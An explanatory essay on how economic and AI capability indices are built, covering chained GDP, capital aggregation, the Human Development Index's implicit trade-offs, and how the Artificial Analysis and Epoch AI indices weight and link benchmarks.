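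Across 13 countries, the welfare measure had a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, partly because the sample runs from Malawi to the United States, which almost any measure of living standards would separate. The two measures still typically differed by about 35%. France had 67% of US income per person but 92% of US welfare, because the French live longer, work less and share income more equally. GDP per person is therefore a fairly good guide to which countries are better off, but a poor guide to how much. The second conclusion depends on the assumed utility function, because a different value for a year of life would change the 92%.

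### What a total hides

Suppose nine households each have an income of 10 and the tenth has 110, for a total of 200. If the tenth household's income rises by 20% and nobody else's changes, total income grows by 11%. The average of the ten households' growth rates is 2%, and the median household gains nothing. Growth in total income weights each household's growth rate by its income, just as a plutocratic price index weights each household's inflation rate by its spending.

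In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on what GDP fails to measure. Their 2009 report recommended paying more attention to household income and consumption than to production, publishing medians and distributions alongside averages, and counting unpaid work. The commission preferred a dashboard of separate indicators to a new total that would replace GDP, and wanted sustainability measured separately. It pointed out that a dial combining a car's speed and remaining fuel into one number would not help the driver.

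Defenders of GDP can accept most of this criticism. A finance ministry that wants to know how much debt the country can carry needs the total, and statisticians can publish the distribution next to it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has done so for personal income since 2020, and the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts encourages other countries to do the same.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the indicators on a dashboard move in different directions. If a policy raises incomes but worsens air quality, a government that adopts it has decided that the income matters more. A dashboard leaves that judgement to the government, whereas a single index builds it into the weights, where few readers will look for it.

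### Do goods that become cheap vanish from real GDP?

John Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, sets these complaints aside and argues that real GDP is misleading even as a measure of production. US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, yet a laptop with an internet connection would have cost many times an average income then, if anyone could have made one. Wentworth attributes this mismatch to statisticians valuing past output at recent prices, which gives almost no weight to goods that have become very cheap. As a result, real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and its curve can stay smooth during a technological revolution.

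The post uses the example of an economy that produces 3 units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people then buy 15 units of brass and still buy 3 units of apples at $1 each. Output triples when measured at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by a factor of 1.36 at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

The Fisher index behind the official US figures gives √(3 × 1.36) = 2.02, so output doubles. Wentworth acknowledges that those figures are chained, but thinks the conclusion is much the same over long periods. To test that, suppose the price of brass repeatedly falls tenfold, and each time people buy five times as much. The table sets real GDP to 1 at the start, and the chained index uses many short links.

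| Tenfold price falls | Brass output | Brass share of spending | Real GDP at original prices | Real GDP at final prices | Chained real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 | 33% | 3 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 13 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 375 | 11% | 63 | 1.01 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 1,875 | 6% | 313 | 1.06 | 4.34 |

The argument is right about GDP at fixed recent prices. Brass output rises 625-fold, but GDP in the column for final prices grows only 6%, nearly all of it at the end. Chained real GDP more than quadruples. It grows fastest, by 95%, during the first price fall, when people still spend a lot on brass. The next three falls add 53%, 28% and 14%, and chained GDP never passes five times its starting level, however cheap brass becomes.

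The growth fades because people spend a shrinking share of their money on brass. If they had bought ten times as much after every tenfold price fall, brass would have kept its 50% share, and each fall would have multiplied chained GDP by √10, or about 3.16, no matter how many falls came before. Jones's economy of computers and oranges behaves this way, so its chained growth never slows. A good that gets cheaper therefore loses weight in chained GDP only if buyers spend a smaller share of their money on it.

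Ege Erdil notes in the comments on Wentworth's post that, over a short period, the change in real GDP is the sum of each good's price times the change in its quantity, Σ p dq. If prices reflect marginal utilities, this sum equals the gain in welfare, measured in money, so real GDP should give little weight to a good that people value little at the margin. Erdil's example is wine made in 2058. Nobody can buy it today at any price, but when it one day becomes cheap, nobody will find the world transformed. Erdil adds that we cannot tell from prices how much life has improved since 1960, because prices contain no information about gains far from the margin.

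Wentworth replied that the first few iPhones were worth far more than the last few, and that the claim was not about welfare but that the GDP curve would look almost the same with or without an electronics revolution. Whelan's figures partly support this claim. Computers added 0.6 percentage points a year to US growth in 1996–98, so chained GDP reflected the revolution. But nobody could have found those 0.6 points by looking at total GDP, because computers were a small part of spending and growth varies by more than that from year to year.

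By the same argument, the post predicts that real GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would use the prices from after the jump. This doesn't follow for chained GDP. If goods that make up 20% of spending became ten times as plentiful in one year and kept their share, chained GDP would rise by 58%. The jump would be hard to see in GDP only if it affected goods with a small share of spending, or if their share collapsed as they became cheap. Smooth GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that no single technology has jumped, but fairly good evidence that nothing has suddenly transformed a large part of what people buy.

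New products are an exception. A commenter, maximkazhenkov, imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, GDP rises a great deal, because each year's extra pills are valued at that year's high price. If it costs pennies from the first day, it adds almost nothing to GDP, which may even fall as hospitals treat fewer patients. Chained GDP leaves out the gain in the second case for the same reason that a matched-model index leaves out the fall from Hicks's reservation price.

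### In what units is capital measured?

Money values give output a clear total within a single year, but for capital even a single-year total is a problem. Economists often write a country's output as Q = f(K, L), where K is the quantity of capital and L the quantity of labour. Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge in England, complained in 1953 that teachers hurry students past this formula in the hope that they will "forget to ask in what units K is measured". *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) recounts the twenty-year dispute that followed, mostly with economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

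Labour seems to have a unit, the hour of work. A loom and a lorry have no common unit, so economists add up their values. But the value of a machine depends on the interest rate. Suppose one machine will earn a single sum of $1,000 after one year and another will earn a single sum of $2,000 after ten years. At 2% interest they are worth $980 and $1,641 today. At 10% they are worth $909 and $771, so the second machine becomes the smaller piece of capital, although neither machine has changed. Valuing machines by what they cost to make does not remove the dependence on interest, because production takes time and the cost includes interest.

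This matters mainly because the theory Robinson attacked uses the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate, not just to describe the capital stock. According to the theory, when there is more capital per worker, an extra unit of it adds less to output, so the return on capital falls. But as Robinson's colleague Piero Sraffa pointed out, a quantity that already depends on the interest rate cannot explain the interest rate.

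### The champagne example

In 1962 Paul Samuelson of MIT tried to show that, in an economy with different kinds of machines, a lower interest rate would always go with more capital per worker, however capital was measured. This would have let defenders of aggregate capital treat the circularity as harmless. But the proof assumed that every industry used capital and labour in the same proportions, which in effect reduced all the goods to one.

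In *A Summing Up* (1966), Samuelson gave a counterexample with two ways of making champagne from labour, time and free grapes. The brandy method uses 7 units of labour to make brandy two periods before the champagne is ready. The wine method uses 2 units of labour to make grape juice three periods before, and 6 units to shake the wine one period before. With an interest rate of r per period and a wage of 1, the methods cost 7(1 + r)² and 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r) respectively.

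| Interest rate | Cost, brandy method | Cost, wine method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Brandy |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Wine |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | Brandy |

With no interest, the brandy method is cheaper because it takes less labour. At moderate rates the wine method is cheaper, because most of its labour comes late and gathers little interest. At very high rates, three periods of compound interest on the first 2 units of labour make the wine method more expensive again. Economists call this reswitching. Because producers use the brandy method at both the lowest and the highest rates, nobody can call one method "more capital-intensive" and expect producers to adopt it whenever interest rates are low.

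The theory's prediction about the quantity of capital also fails. In a cellar that finishes one unit of champagne each period, everything can be valued at cost, including interest, just after the period's work. At an interest rate of 100%, the brandy method has a new batch worth 7 and a one-period-old batch worth 14, so there is 21 of capital for 7 workers, or 3 each. The wine method has batches worth 2, 4 and 14, so there is 20 for 8 workers, or 2.5 each. An economy with an interest rate just below 100% uses the wine method, so it has less capital per worker than one with a rate just above 100%, although the theory predicted it would have more.

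Samuelson conceded that the traditional account "cannot be universally valid". A common reply was that such cases are curiosities, and later studies of input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, have found reswitching to be rare. But Baqaee and Farhi (2018) show in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions* that the traditional account can fail even without reswitching. They changed the example so that producers shift smoothly between the methods instead of switching all at once. Exact reswitching then disappears, but capital per worker still rises over some ranges of the interest rate and falls over others.

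Robinson herself came to think reswitching was unimportant. Her deeper objection was that the example compares separate economies, each settled at its own interest rate, and does not show how one economy would move from one state to another.

### When can machines be added together?

Franklin Fisher, an MIT economist, worked out what must be true for a single quantity of capital to exist. The number of lorries that one loom is worth in production must not depend on the number of workers. If a loom adds as much output as two lorries when a country has 10 million workers, but as much as three when it has 20 million, there is no fixed rate for converting looms into lorries, and so no single K that works in f(K, L) for every number of workers.

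Suppose many firms make the same product, each with its own kind of capital, and labour can move freely between them. Fisher proved in 1965 that their capital adds up to a single quantity only if every firm has the same production function, apart from a factor for how efficient its capital is. One firm's machine may count as two of another's, but it must combine with labour in the same way. Baqaee and Farhi extend the result to economies in which firms buy from each other. They find that the conditions hold only by coincidence, so a slight change in the technology breaks them. Similarly, an hour of work is a common unit of labour only if skilled and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes.

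The criticisms still allow a weaker kind of aggregate, one that is accurate for small changes. In a competitive economy, if lorries earn 4% of national income, then 1% more lorries raise output by about 0.04%. A statistician can therefore build a capital index by weighting each kind of machine by its share of income. Baqaee and Farhi show that this index fails for larger changes, because it can't be used to predict how the shares themselves will change. Erdil makes a similar point about real GDP. In both cases, the weights come from prices and are valid near the point where those prices were observed.

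### Does a good fit vindicate the aggregate?

The critics won the theoretical argument, but most economists kept using aggregate capital. Cohen and Harcourt describe how aggregate capital fell out of favour in the 1970s and returned in the 1980s with new theories of growth and business cycles. Baqaee and Farhi think the critics lost in practice because they had no replacement for it. A model that tracked every kind of machine needed data and computing power that nobody had, whereas the usual production function needs only one or two numbers, such as labour's share of income. Robert Solow, who built the best-known growth model on aggregate capital, conceded early that a single measure of capital is strictly valid only in special cases, but defended it as an approximation that captures how economies grow.

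The obvious evidence for such a defence is that the function fits the data very well, but Felipe and McCombie argue in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* that this fit is an accident of accounting. The function's most common form is Q = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where A stands for technology and the exponents are close to labour's and capital's shares of income.

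Economy-wide data record output in money, and by definition that money goes to either labour or capital, so Q = wL + rK, where w is the average wage and r the average return on capital. Suppose labour always receives 70%. Then wL = 0.7Q and rK = 0.3Q. Since Q is the same as Q^0.7 × Q^0.3, we can write

Q = (wL / 0.7)^0.7 × (rK / 0.3)^0.3 = 1.84 × (w^0.7 × r^0.3) × L^0.7 × K^0.3

This is the production function, with a mixture of wages and returns in place of the technology term. The derivation assumes nothing about how anyone produces anything, and it works whether or not capital meets Fisher's conditions. Any economy with stable income shares will appear to have such a function. In 1971 Fisher simulated economies that had no aggregate production function, and the formula still fitted them well whenever labour's share happened to be steady.

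In 1974 Anwar Shaikh of the New School made the point with invented data that spelled "HUMBUG" when plotted. Using Solow's method, which calculates A separately for each year, he got an almost perfect fit. Solow answered that the method was never meant as a test. When he ran an ordinary regression on the same data, in which technology had to improve at a steady rate, the fit disappeared. Real data pass that test more often, so a good fit does show that income shares were stable and that the mixture of wages and returns grew smoothly. But these are facts about incomes, and they could be true under many different technologies.

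*Aggregation in Production Functions* (Felipe and Fisher, 2003) calls the aggregation problems "insurmountable". Breaking the economy into industries doesn't help, because the same accounting identity holds for each industry's money values. An engineer who records tonnes of steel, furnace-hours and hours of work can test a production function, because no accounting rule links those quantities. A whole economy has no such physical totals to test one on.

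## Can an index be justified when its components have no prices?

Price indices and GDP take their weights from what people pay, and prices show roughly how much of one good buyers would give up for another. National life expectancy and correct answers on a physics test have no prices, so an index that combines such things, usually called a composite index, needs another source of weights. Either a committee chooses them or a statistician derives them from the correlations between components.

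Neither method copes well with splitting a component in two, which spending shares handle automatically. If a statistician splits bread into brown and white, their shares of spending add up to the old share for bread, so bread counts for no more than before. But when a committee gives every component equal weight, splitting one in two doubles its weight relative to the others.

Correlations can make this worse. Suppose an index covers three coding tests and one translation test. Scores on the coding tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with translation. A common method uses the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation in scores. Here it gives coding 87% of the weight and translation 13%. With three translation tests and one coding test, and the same pattern of correlations, translation gets 87% and coding 13%. The weights depend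 on which tests people wrote, not on whether anyone needs code more than translations.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme launched in 1990 as an alternative to income per person. It gives equal weight to life expectancy, education and income. The programme makes the three comparable by placing each on a scale between a fixed minimum and maximum. On the 2010 scale, life expectancy ran from 20 to 83.2 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 47 scored (47 − 20) / (83.2 − 20) = 0.43. The index uses the logarithm of income because an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor country than to a rich one.

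Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. A country scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) and one scoring (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) both got 0.7, so good health and schooling could fully make up for poverty. The UN programme then switched to the geometric mean, which gives the first country 0.62 and the second 0.7.

The geometric mean also makes the choice of maximum less important. Raising the maximum for life expectancy multiplies every country's score by the same constant, so the ratio between any two countries' HDIs stays the same. Changing the minimum does alter these ratios, because it changes which life expectancy scores zero.

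### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2010), Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, called the HDI and similar measures "mashup" indices, meaning that their makers get little guidance from theory or practice and so can choose the components and weights fairly freely. The makers usually publish the weights, but these apply to rescaled scores, so few readers can work out from "one third each" how much income the index treats as equal to a year of life.

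In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), Ravallion calculated how large a loss of income would offset one more year of life expectancy in the index. In that year's data, Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 and an income of $176 per person. One more year of life would raise its life-expectancy score by a twenty-seventh, or 3.7%. Because the index uses a geometric mean, a 3.7% fall in the income score would cancel this out. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum of $163, so its income score was close to zero, and a very small loss would reduce it by 3.7%. Ravallion put that loss at $0.51 per person, compared with almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

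The arithmetic mean would have valued the year at about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The UN programme had adopted the geometric mean so that a country could not easily offset a failure in one dimension with success in another. In the poorest countries it had the opposite effect on health, since a little economic growth could now offset a fall in life expectancy. The result also depended heavily on the minimum income. With a minimum of $100, as in later editions, the same calculation would have given about $3.70.

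Prices would not settle what a year of life is worth either, and few people would want them to. But when a price index treats one phone as equal to 10 kilograms of bread, that is because buyers faced that exchange and chose accordingly. Nobody in Zimbabwe chose to exchange a year of life for 51 cents, and the people who designed the index that implies this rate were probably unaware of it.

### Weights that anyone can see

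Amartya Sen, who helped to design the HDI, was at first reluctant to reduce human development to one number. Mahbub ul Haq, who created the index, persuaded him that only an equally crude measure could compete with national income for attention. Sen came to defend explicit weights because the public can discuss and change them. Critics of GDP point out that market prices also contain value judgements, since they reflect the preferences of people with more money more heavily. A government that has agreed to treat health, education and income as equally important can use an index to track them on that basis, even if market prices would imply different weights.

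Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who worked on the 2010 revision, also rejected Ravallion's reading of the trade-offs. They see the HDI as a measure of what people are able to do and be. Since it includes income only as a stand-in for abilities other than living long and being educated, they don't consider 51 cents a price for a year of life.

This answers the charge that the UN programme values poor people's lives at almost nothing, but a government that wanted a higher HDI could still get one by accepting large losses in health for small gains in income. People can only agree to priorities they understand, so the index's makers would have to publish the trade-offs, as Ravallion recommended, along with the weights.

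Some comparisons don't require agreement on the weights. If one country is ahead of another in health, education and income, it ranks higher with any positive weights. The weights decide the order only when each country leads on at least one component.

### An average that depends on the reference

Computer engineers met a related problem when summarising benchmark results. They often divided each system's scores by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios, but the choice of reference could change which system looked better. Suppose system A scores 10 and 40 on two tests, and system B scores 20 on both. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so A looks 25% better. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so B looks 25% better.

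Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned against this in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). They advised engineers to use the geometric mean for ratios, and proved that it is the only average that satisfies three simple requirements. One is that multiplying two sets of ratios together and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging each set and then multiplying the averages. The geometric mean of A's ratios is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 whichever machine is the reference, so it rates the systems equal. The arithmetic mean fails here for the same reason that the Carli price index fails the time reversal test, since swapping the reference machine is like swapping the earlier and later dates.

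Consistency does not make the answer useful, however. James Smith objected in 1988 that users care about how long their work takes. If the scores above are times in seconds, A needs 50 seconds to run both jobs and B needs 40. B is faster for anyone who runs the two jobs equally often, although the geometric means are equal. Seconds can be added, just as money values can, and the number of times a user runs each job is a meaningful weight. Fleming and Wallace themselves accepted adding raw results when the total means something.

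Shares of correct answers are harder to handle because their zero point is unclear. For example, suppose two AI models take two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. The first model gets 30% right on one test and 80% on the other, and the second gets 40% and 60%.

| What the geometric mean is applied to | First model | Second model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 49.0 | 49.0 | Equal |
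| Share correct, minus the 25% expected from guessing | 16.6 | 22.9 | Second |
| Share wrong (lower is better) | 37.4 | 49.0 | First |

All three rows use the same results. Subtracting 25 makes the first model's 30% look very weak, while counting errors makes its 80% look very strong. An arithmetic mean puts the first model ahead in every row, but only because both tests are scored out of 100. If the first test's scores were tripled, the second model would lead. The commensurability test, which lets economists measure each good in its own unit, assumes that the unit has a true zero.

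### Does the score have a cause behind it?

Committees would matter less if all the components measured the same thing. Several thermometers in one room will give similar readings because they all measure the room's temperature, so replacing one with another does not change what they measure. Psychologists call a model like this reflective, because the readings reflect an underlying cause. In a formative model, the total only summarises its parts and does not cause them. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation.

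The distinction matters for intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and the traditional explanation is a general ability, known as g, that affects performance on all of them. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, point out that the same correlations could arise without g. In their mutualism model, abilities such as memory, language and spatial skill become correlated because they help each other develop. In this model, IQ is an index like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices but does not cause economic growth.

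Process-overlap theory, a more recent account, reaches a similar view of IQ for different reasons. Most tests require people to hold information in mind and ignore distractions, so weakness in these processes lowers scores on many tests at once. The processes are separate, and none has to be involved in every test. Data simulated on this assumption still fit a model with a strong general factor, g, so a good fit can't show that g is real. Similarly, Franklin Fisher's simulated economies fitted a production function that did not exist.

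Van der Maas and colleagues argue that if IQ is only an index, there is no universally best way to calculate it. On their view, people should choose the version that best predicts whatever they care about, such as success at school or work, and that version could reasonably include the number of books somebody owns. Replacing one subtest with another can also change what the index measures.

In practice this may make little difference if the tests are varied enough. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three different batteries of intelligence tests and found that the general factors from the three were almost perfectly correlated. This suggests that a broad index of human abilities depends little on who selects the tests, though it doesn't settle whether g is a cause. An AI index would need its own evidence, because the correlations among people's abilities may not hold for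 AI models.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis index is a composite index of the committee kind. Artificial Analysis describes the current version, 5.0.1, as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category weighted 25%. The last column of the table shows how many points one fully solved task adds to a model's total out of 100, which is the test's weight divided by its number of tasks.

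| Category | Test | What it covers | Weight | Tasks | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | 91 | Not fixed |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
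| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% | 3,000 | 0.003 for recall |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

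Ravallion calculated trade-offs like these for the HDI. One physics problem counts as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond. That may be sensible, because the physics problems probably take much more work, but no user has had to choose between them. The fixed category weights do at least prevent a category from gaining influence just because someone adds more tests to it.

AA-Briefcase has no fixed value per task because part of its score comes from comparing pairs of models' work. The company expresses the score as an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, and sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000. To put the rating on the same scale as the other tests, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore counts as much as 5 percentage points on FrontierCode, or between six and seven software tasks. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect of each Elo point without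 changing the published weight of 15%. Setting the zero at 500 is as arbitrary as the HDI's choice of minimum income, so a total of 58 does not mean that a model is 26% more capable than one with 46.

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 of its index in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and trailed it by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving about 12 percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would have removed a one-point lead. That is a large shift, but the company had just given each test 15% of the weight, and neither was in the previous version. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Some of those wins may be luck, but the choice of tests may well affect which model ranks first.

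Some other Artificial Analysis indices each cover one field, such as law or finance, and weight capabilities by how often they appear in that field's work, using an outside catalogue of work activities similar to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to AA-Briefcase. These weights are easier to defend than a round 25%, but how often people do a task doesn't show how much it is worth. An accountant may answer fifty emails a day and sign off the annual accounts once a year, yet the sign-off may be worth more than any of the emails.

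### A new basket without a link

Artificial Analysis changes the basket often. By October 2026, it had dropped, replaced or revised every test in January's version 4.0. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in September because models had saturated it. Until then, it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out, but it decided that frontier models were improving too fast to wait. Statistical agencies face the same conflict between keeping an index stable and keeping it current, and they deal with it by chain-linking.

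The Intelligence Index has no such link. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3.0. The blogger datamager found that a change of version had lowered published scores by about 30% on average and by up to 50%. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, therefore keeps scores from different versions in separate fields of an online gallery of language models. Few models have scores in both fields, and on 2 November 2026 only 15 of the gallery's 110 models had a total for version 5.0.

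Linking the versions through models scored on both would not work well anyway, because the result would depend on which model provided the link. In version 4.3, the best open model (one that anyone can download, or will be able to once its developer releases it) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5.0, the gap was 12 points. If both versions covered the same models, adding a constant to every score would have left the gap at 3, and multiplying every score by a constant would have widened it to 12 only if the constant were 4.

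Much of the wider gap comes from two of the tests added in version 5.0. The open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 31 points below Opus on HLE-Diamond and 25 below on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these differences account for almost 7 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index, Kimi had the highest score of any model. Each gap is correct for its own basket, as the Laspeyres and Paasche indices are for theirs, but economists can compare their two baskets at prices that people paid.

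The index can still support some statements about the past. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis observed that one or two companies at a time had held the lead for most of the period since late 2022. That observation depends only on which models came first at each date, not on how far apart they were. To measure how far the frontier has moved, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0. It estimates this index with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that infers the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models from the same scores.

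## How are AI benchmarks stitched into one scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory. Suppose one student gets 60% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one. If enough other students took both exams, their results show how much harder the first exam is, so the two scores can be compared. The index compares AI models across benchmarks in the same way. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 174, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169.

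### A curve for each benchmark

The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, which Epoch AI calls its slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* justifies the shape by assuming that scores stay near zero while the benchmark is too hard, then rise roughly in line with capability until it becomes too easy.

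Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates discrimination with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

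The formula is easier to work with the other way round:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 3 for 95%.

This closely resembles the regression that Diewert and Shimizu suggest for products with high turnover, in which the logarithm of a price is a price level for the month plus a quality factor for the product. The main difference is α, which measures how fast each benchmark responds to capability. In the price regression, every price is expected to double when the general price level doubles, so no product needs its own rate of response. Benchmark scores have no common unit like money, so the index needs a separate estimate of α for each benchmark.

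### A link worked by hand

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A model scores 95% on it, so its capability is about 3. The same model scores 50% on a new benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3. A newer model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which gives α(C − 3) = 1, where α is the new benchmark's discrimination and C is the newer model's capability. C is 4 if α is 1, but 3.5 if α is 2.

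The first model can't settle which is right, because a model at the benchmark's difficulty scores 50% whatever the discrimination. Even if it had scored 60%, there would be one equation for two unknowns, the new benchmark's difficulty and its discrimination. A second bridging model provides the other equation. Suppose it scores 88% on the old benchmark, for a capability of 2:

| | Score on old benchmark | Capability | Score on new benchmark if α = 1 | Score on new benchmark if α = 2 |
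|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bridging model | 95% | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Second bridging model | 88% | 2 | 27% | 12% |
| Newer model | Not tested | 4 or 3.5 | 73% | 73% |

The newer model's capability is 4 if the second bridging model scores 27% on the new benchmark, and 3.5 if it scores 12%. The two bridging models must differ in capability, because two equally capable models would give the same equation twice.

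Bridging models serve the same purpose as matched products in a price index. The same models are scored on both benchmarks, so any difference between their two scores should come from the benchmarks. Nordhaus could link two computer benchmarks with a single machine because both measured speed, which has a true zero, so he needed only a conversion factor. Capability has no true zero, so linking two AI benchmarks is more like working out the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which takes two known points.

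The link also depends on the accuracy of the 95% score. If luck accounted for two points of it in either direction, the first model's capability could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.5. The new benchmark's difficulty and the capability of every model tested only on that benchmark would shift with it. An error of two points at 50% would move the estimate by only 0.08. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar calculation with a simplified version of the index and finds that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, compared with about 4 points for a score of 95%.

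Real links can be much worse than this one. In an earlier Epoch AI dataset, only five models had scores on both GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics competition. All five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% and 1%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash got 82% and 4%. If those two were the only bridging models, the competition's estimated discrimination would be negative, as if more capable models did worse on it. A difference between 1% and 4% could easily be noise, so the index has to rely on less direct links through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

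### Fitting all the links at once

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, most of them older tests such as MMLU. Few models have scores on many of these benchmarks. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 20% of the 6,802 in a complete table.

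Developers can choose which results to publish, whereas a shop can't easily hide its prices. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and using leaderboards that report every result. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more.

Before fitting the statistical model, Epoch AI adjusts the scores. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a score of 55% becomes (55 − 25) / 75 = 40%. Epoch AI also raises scores on benchmarks with known errors. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had errors in 43% of its problems, which leaves a maximum of 57%, so GPT-5's 25% at medium effort becomes 25 / 57 = 44%. This assumes that the errors lowered every model's score by the same proportion. For a model tested at several settings, such as different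 amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark.

The original method then chose all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together, so as to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. It also added a small penalty for large values, which statisticians call regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty for M models and B benchmarks as

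0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (Σα² + ΣD² + ΣC²)

Without a penalty, a model that scored 100% on every test would have no finite capability estimate, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. Suppose a model's only result is 100% on the old benchmark in the example. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the penalty gives it a capability of about 3.3. That number comes from the penalty and contains almost no information about the model. The penalty hardly affects the estimate for a model with several middling scores.

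In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced this method with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a source of better-justified uncertainty estimates. The method starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and uses benchmark scores to narrow each range. The published ECI is the mean of the values that remain plausible. Those values can also be used to calculate, for instance, a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that for models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved ECI scores by only about one point on average.

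The starting ranges for capability and difficulty are so wide that they have little influence, but the method assumes that most benchmarks have similar discriminations. In the example with a single bridging model, this assumption would have to stand in for the missing equation. With a typical spread under Epoch AI's settings, about two-thirds of discriminations lie between 0.61 and 1.65, which puts the newer model's capability between about 3.6 and 4.6. To exclude such cases, the index now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores are between 10% and 90%.

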